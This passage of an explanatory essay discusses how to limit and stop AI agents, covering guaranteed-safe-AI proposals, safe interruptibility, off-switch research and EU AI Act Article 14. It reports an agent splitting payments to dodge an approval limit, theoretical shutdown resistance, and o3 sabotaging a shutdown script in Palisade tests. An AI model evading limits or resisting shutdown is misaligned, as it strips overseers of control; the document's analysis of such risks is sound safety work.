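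Traders can change their behaviour when they see a limit approaching, and AI agents might too, whereas a train does not speed up because its emergency brake is about to come on. An agent that needs approval for payments above $500 could make three payments of $400 instead. A limit on the running total would prevent this.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal would put limits on the consequences of an agent's actions. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may miss failures and the system will meet situations that the tests did not include. They propose three components:

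- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

TVM has simple versions of all three. The track data and braking tables are its world model, the permitted speed is its specification, and the on-board computer checks one against the other. Simplex and shielding also rely on a world model.

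One of the paper's examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification would rule out sequences that help produce germs or poisons. The world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease, and the verifier would check that the risk from each sequence stayed below a set limit.

The paper ranks versions of each component by the safety they would provide. The options for world models range from having none, through a learned simulator nobody can inspect, to models verified against the laws of physics. Verifiers have eleven levels, from no guarantee to a proof short enough for people to check. Dalrymple and colleagues consider only the top three levels strong enough, which excludes even sophisticated automated testing.

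### Can anyone model the open world?

One objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) adds that a proof applies to the symbols in a model, and that nobody can measure the state of something like a human body in the detail a proof would need. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this, noting that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

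They offer three replies. The world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that satisfies the specification in the model will satisfy it in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

This is honest, but the resulting guarantee may be worthless. If the model is wrong once in 1,000 steps, a plan of 1,000 steps has a guaranteed success rate of only 37%. A 99% guarantee would require a model that is wrong at most once in 100,000 steps. People are especially hard to predict, so the paper suggests allowing for a range of human behaviour. But if that range includes everything a malicious person might do with an answer, the verifier may have to reject almost everything.

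Another reply is that an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. That may be true, but the system's knowledge could be as hard to inspect as the rest of its workings. A safety guarantee also has to cover every route to harm, not just the one that a dangerous plan needs to succeed.

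Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is their best reply, since regulators can then dispute the assumptions. But it is not a reason to expect a strong guarantee, and some assumptions are much easier to check than others. A spending cap, for example, assumes only that every payment passes through the program that counts them.

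Since 2024, AI systems have become able to write machine-checked proofs of difficult theorems, which helps with the verifier, but world models are further behind. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model and build a simplified, verifiable version of it as they go. It cites methods for measuring the error this simplification introduces, but presents the whole system as a vision. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review citing 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions do not make a world model safe to act on. An error in observation, memory or planning can still lead to a dangerous decision, and may persist when the model updates itself.

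The parts of the proposal closest to practical use need very little knowledge of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues list computers that provably reject a login without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain germs, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. These examples are more like the limits on permissions and spending than like a model of society. The group argues that they would be useful even if the larger programme failed.

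### Is a stopped agent safe?

Every limit described so far either refuses an action or stops the system. When Knight stopped sending orders, it still held the unwanted positions and was exposed to changes in their prices. An AI agent can leave similar problems behind when it is stopped.

An agent moving customer records from one database to another can lose a record if it is stopped after deleting the original but before writing the copy. If it writes the copy first, the worst result is a duplicate, which somebody can remove later. Databases can also group changes into a transaction, so that either all or none take effect, but no transaction can recall an email or undo a completed payment. Designers can make stopping safer by dividing work into steps that each end in an acceptable state, although the agent then needs time to finish its current step.

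Other people may also depend on the agent. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose controller nobody should switch off while the car is moving. They recommend a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. For an agent that manages a data centre's cooling, the backup could be a thermostat that turns the fans to full power. An agent that answers a hospital's telephones would need people ready to take over.

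Finally, ending the agent's own process may not stop any programs it has started, tasks it has scheduled or agents it has passed work to. Cancelling the passwords and keys they all use would stop more of them, but would not affect a copy of the model on somebody else's computers.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Like the vigilance device on a train, this arrangement stops the system if nobody responds, which helps only where stopping is safe.

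### Will an agent let people stop it?

A learning agent may change its behaviour because people interrupt it. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) gives the example of a robot that earns rewards for sorting boxes indoors or carrying them in from outside. Whenever it rains, a person switches the robot off and takes it inside, so it earns less for outdoor work and may learn to stay indoors even in good weather.

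Orseau and Armstrong look for learning methods that ignore the effect of interruptions. Q-learning, a common method, already does so under their assumptions, because it estimates the value of the best next action, whichever action the agent takes. A related method, Sarsa, learns from the action taken, even if an interruption forced it, but a small change corrects this. The result concerns what an agent learns from interruptions. It does not guarantee that stopping the agent is harmless, or that every agent capable of planning will not interfere with its off switch.

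*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models a robot that is unsure what a person wants. The robot has a reason to let the person switch it off, because that decision is evidence of what they want. Ryan Carey replied in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that this incentive can disappear if the robot has a mistaken model of the person's preferences. Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) proves that agents meeting some apparently harmless conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press of a shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so.

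In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of mathematics problems and warned it that a script would shut down the computer before it had solved them all. The model sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. It still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the interference stopped once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task, which suggests that conflicting instructions caused much of it.

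The model had permission to edit the script. Whatever a model's reasons for interfering, developers can put the shutdown control on a separate machine that the model cannot access. A model skilled at hacking might still break in, so restricting permissions reduces the dependence on the model's cooperation but does not eliminate it.

### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

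The wording distinguishes stopping from safety, but Article 14 gives the decision to a person and does not require an automatic override like TVM's speed supervision. A person with a stop button would have been too slow to keep Knight within $2 million. The American market access rule is more specific, since it requires controls that block orders above a set amount before they reach the market. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a warning that many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

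Article 14 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of what they are used for, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products. Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Trains, cars and aircraft come under their own safety laws, and the EU must take Article 14 into account when it writes new rules on AI for them.

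It is less clear how many general-purpose agents the article will cover. The law firm Hogan Lovells says the Commission's draft guidelines could treat such an agent as high-risk if its documentation does not consistently exclude high-risk uses.

The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only the quality management standard for high-risk systems has appeared. Developers therefore have no harmonised standard for deciding whether an agent has stopped in a safe state.
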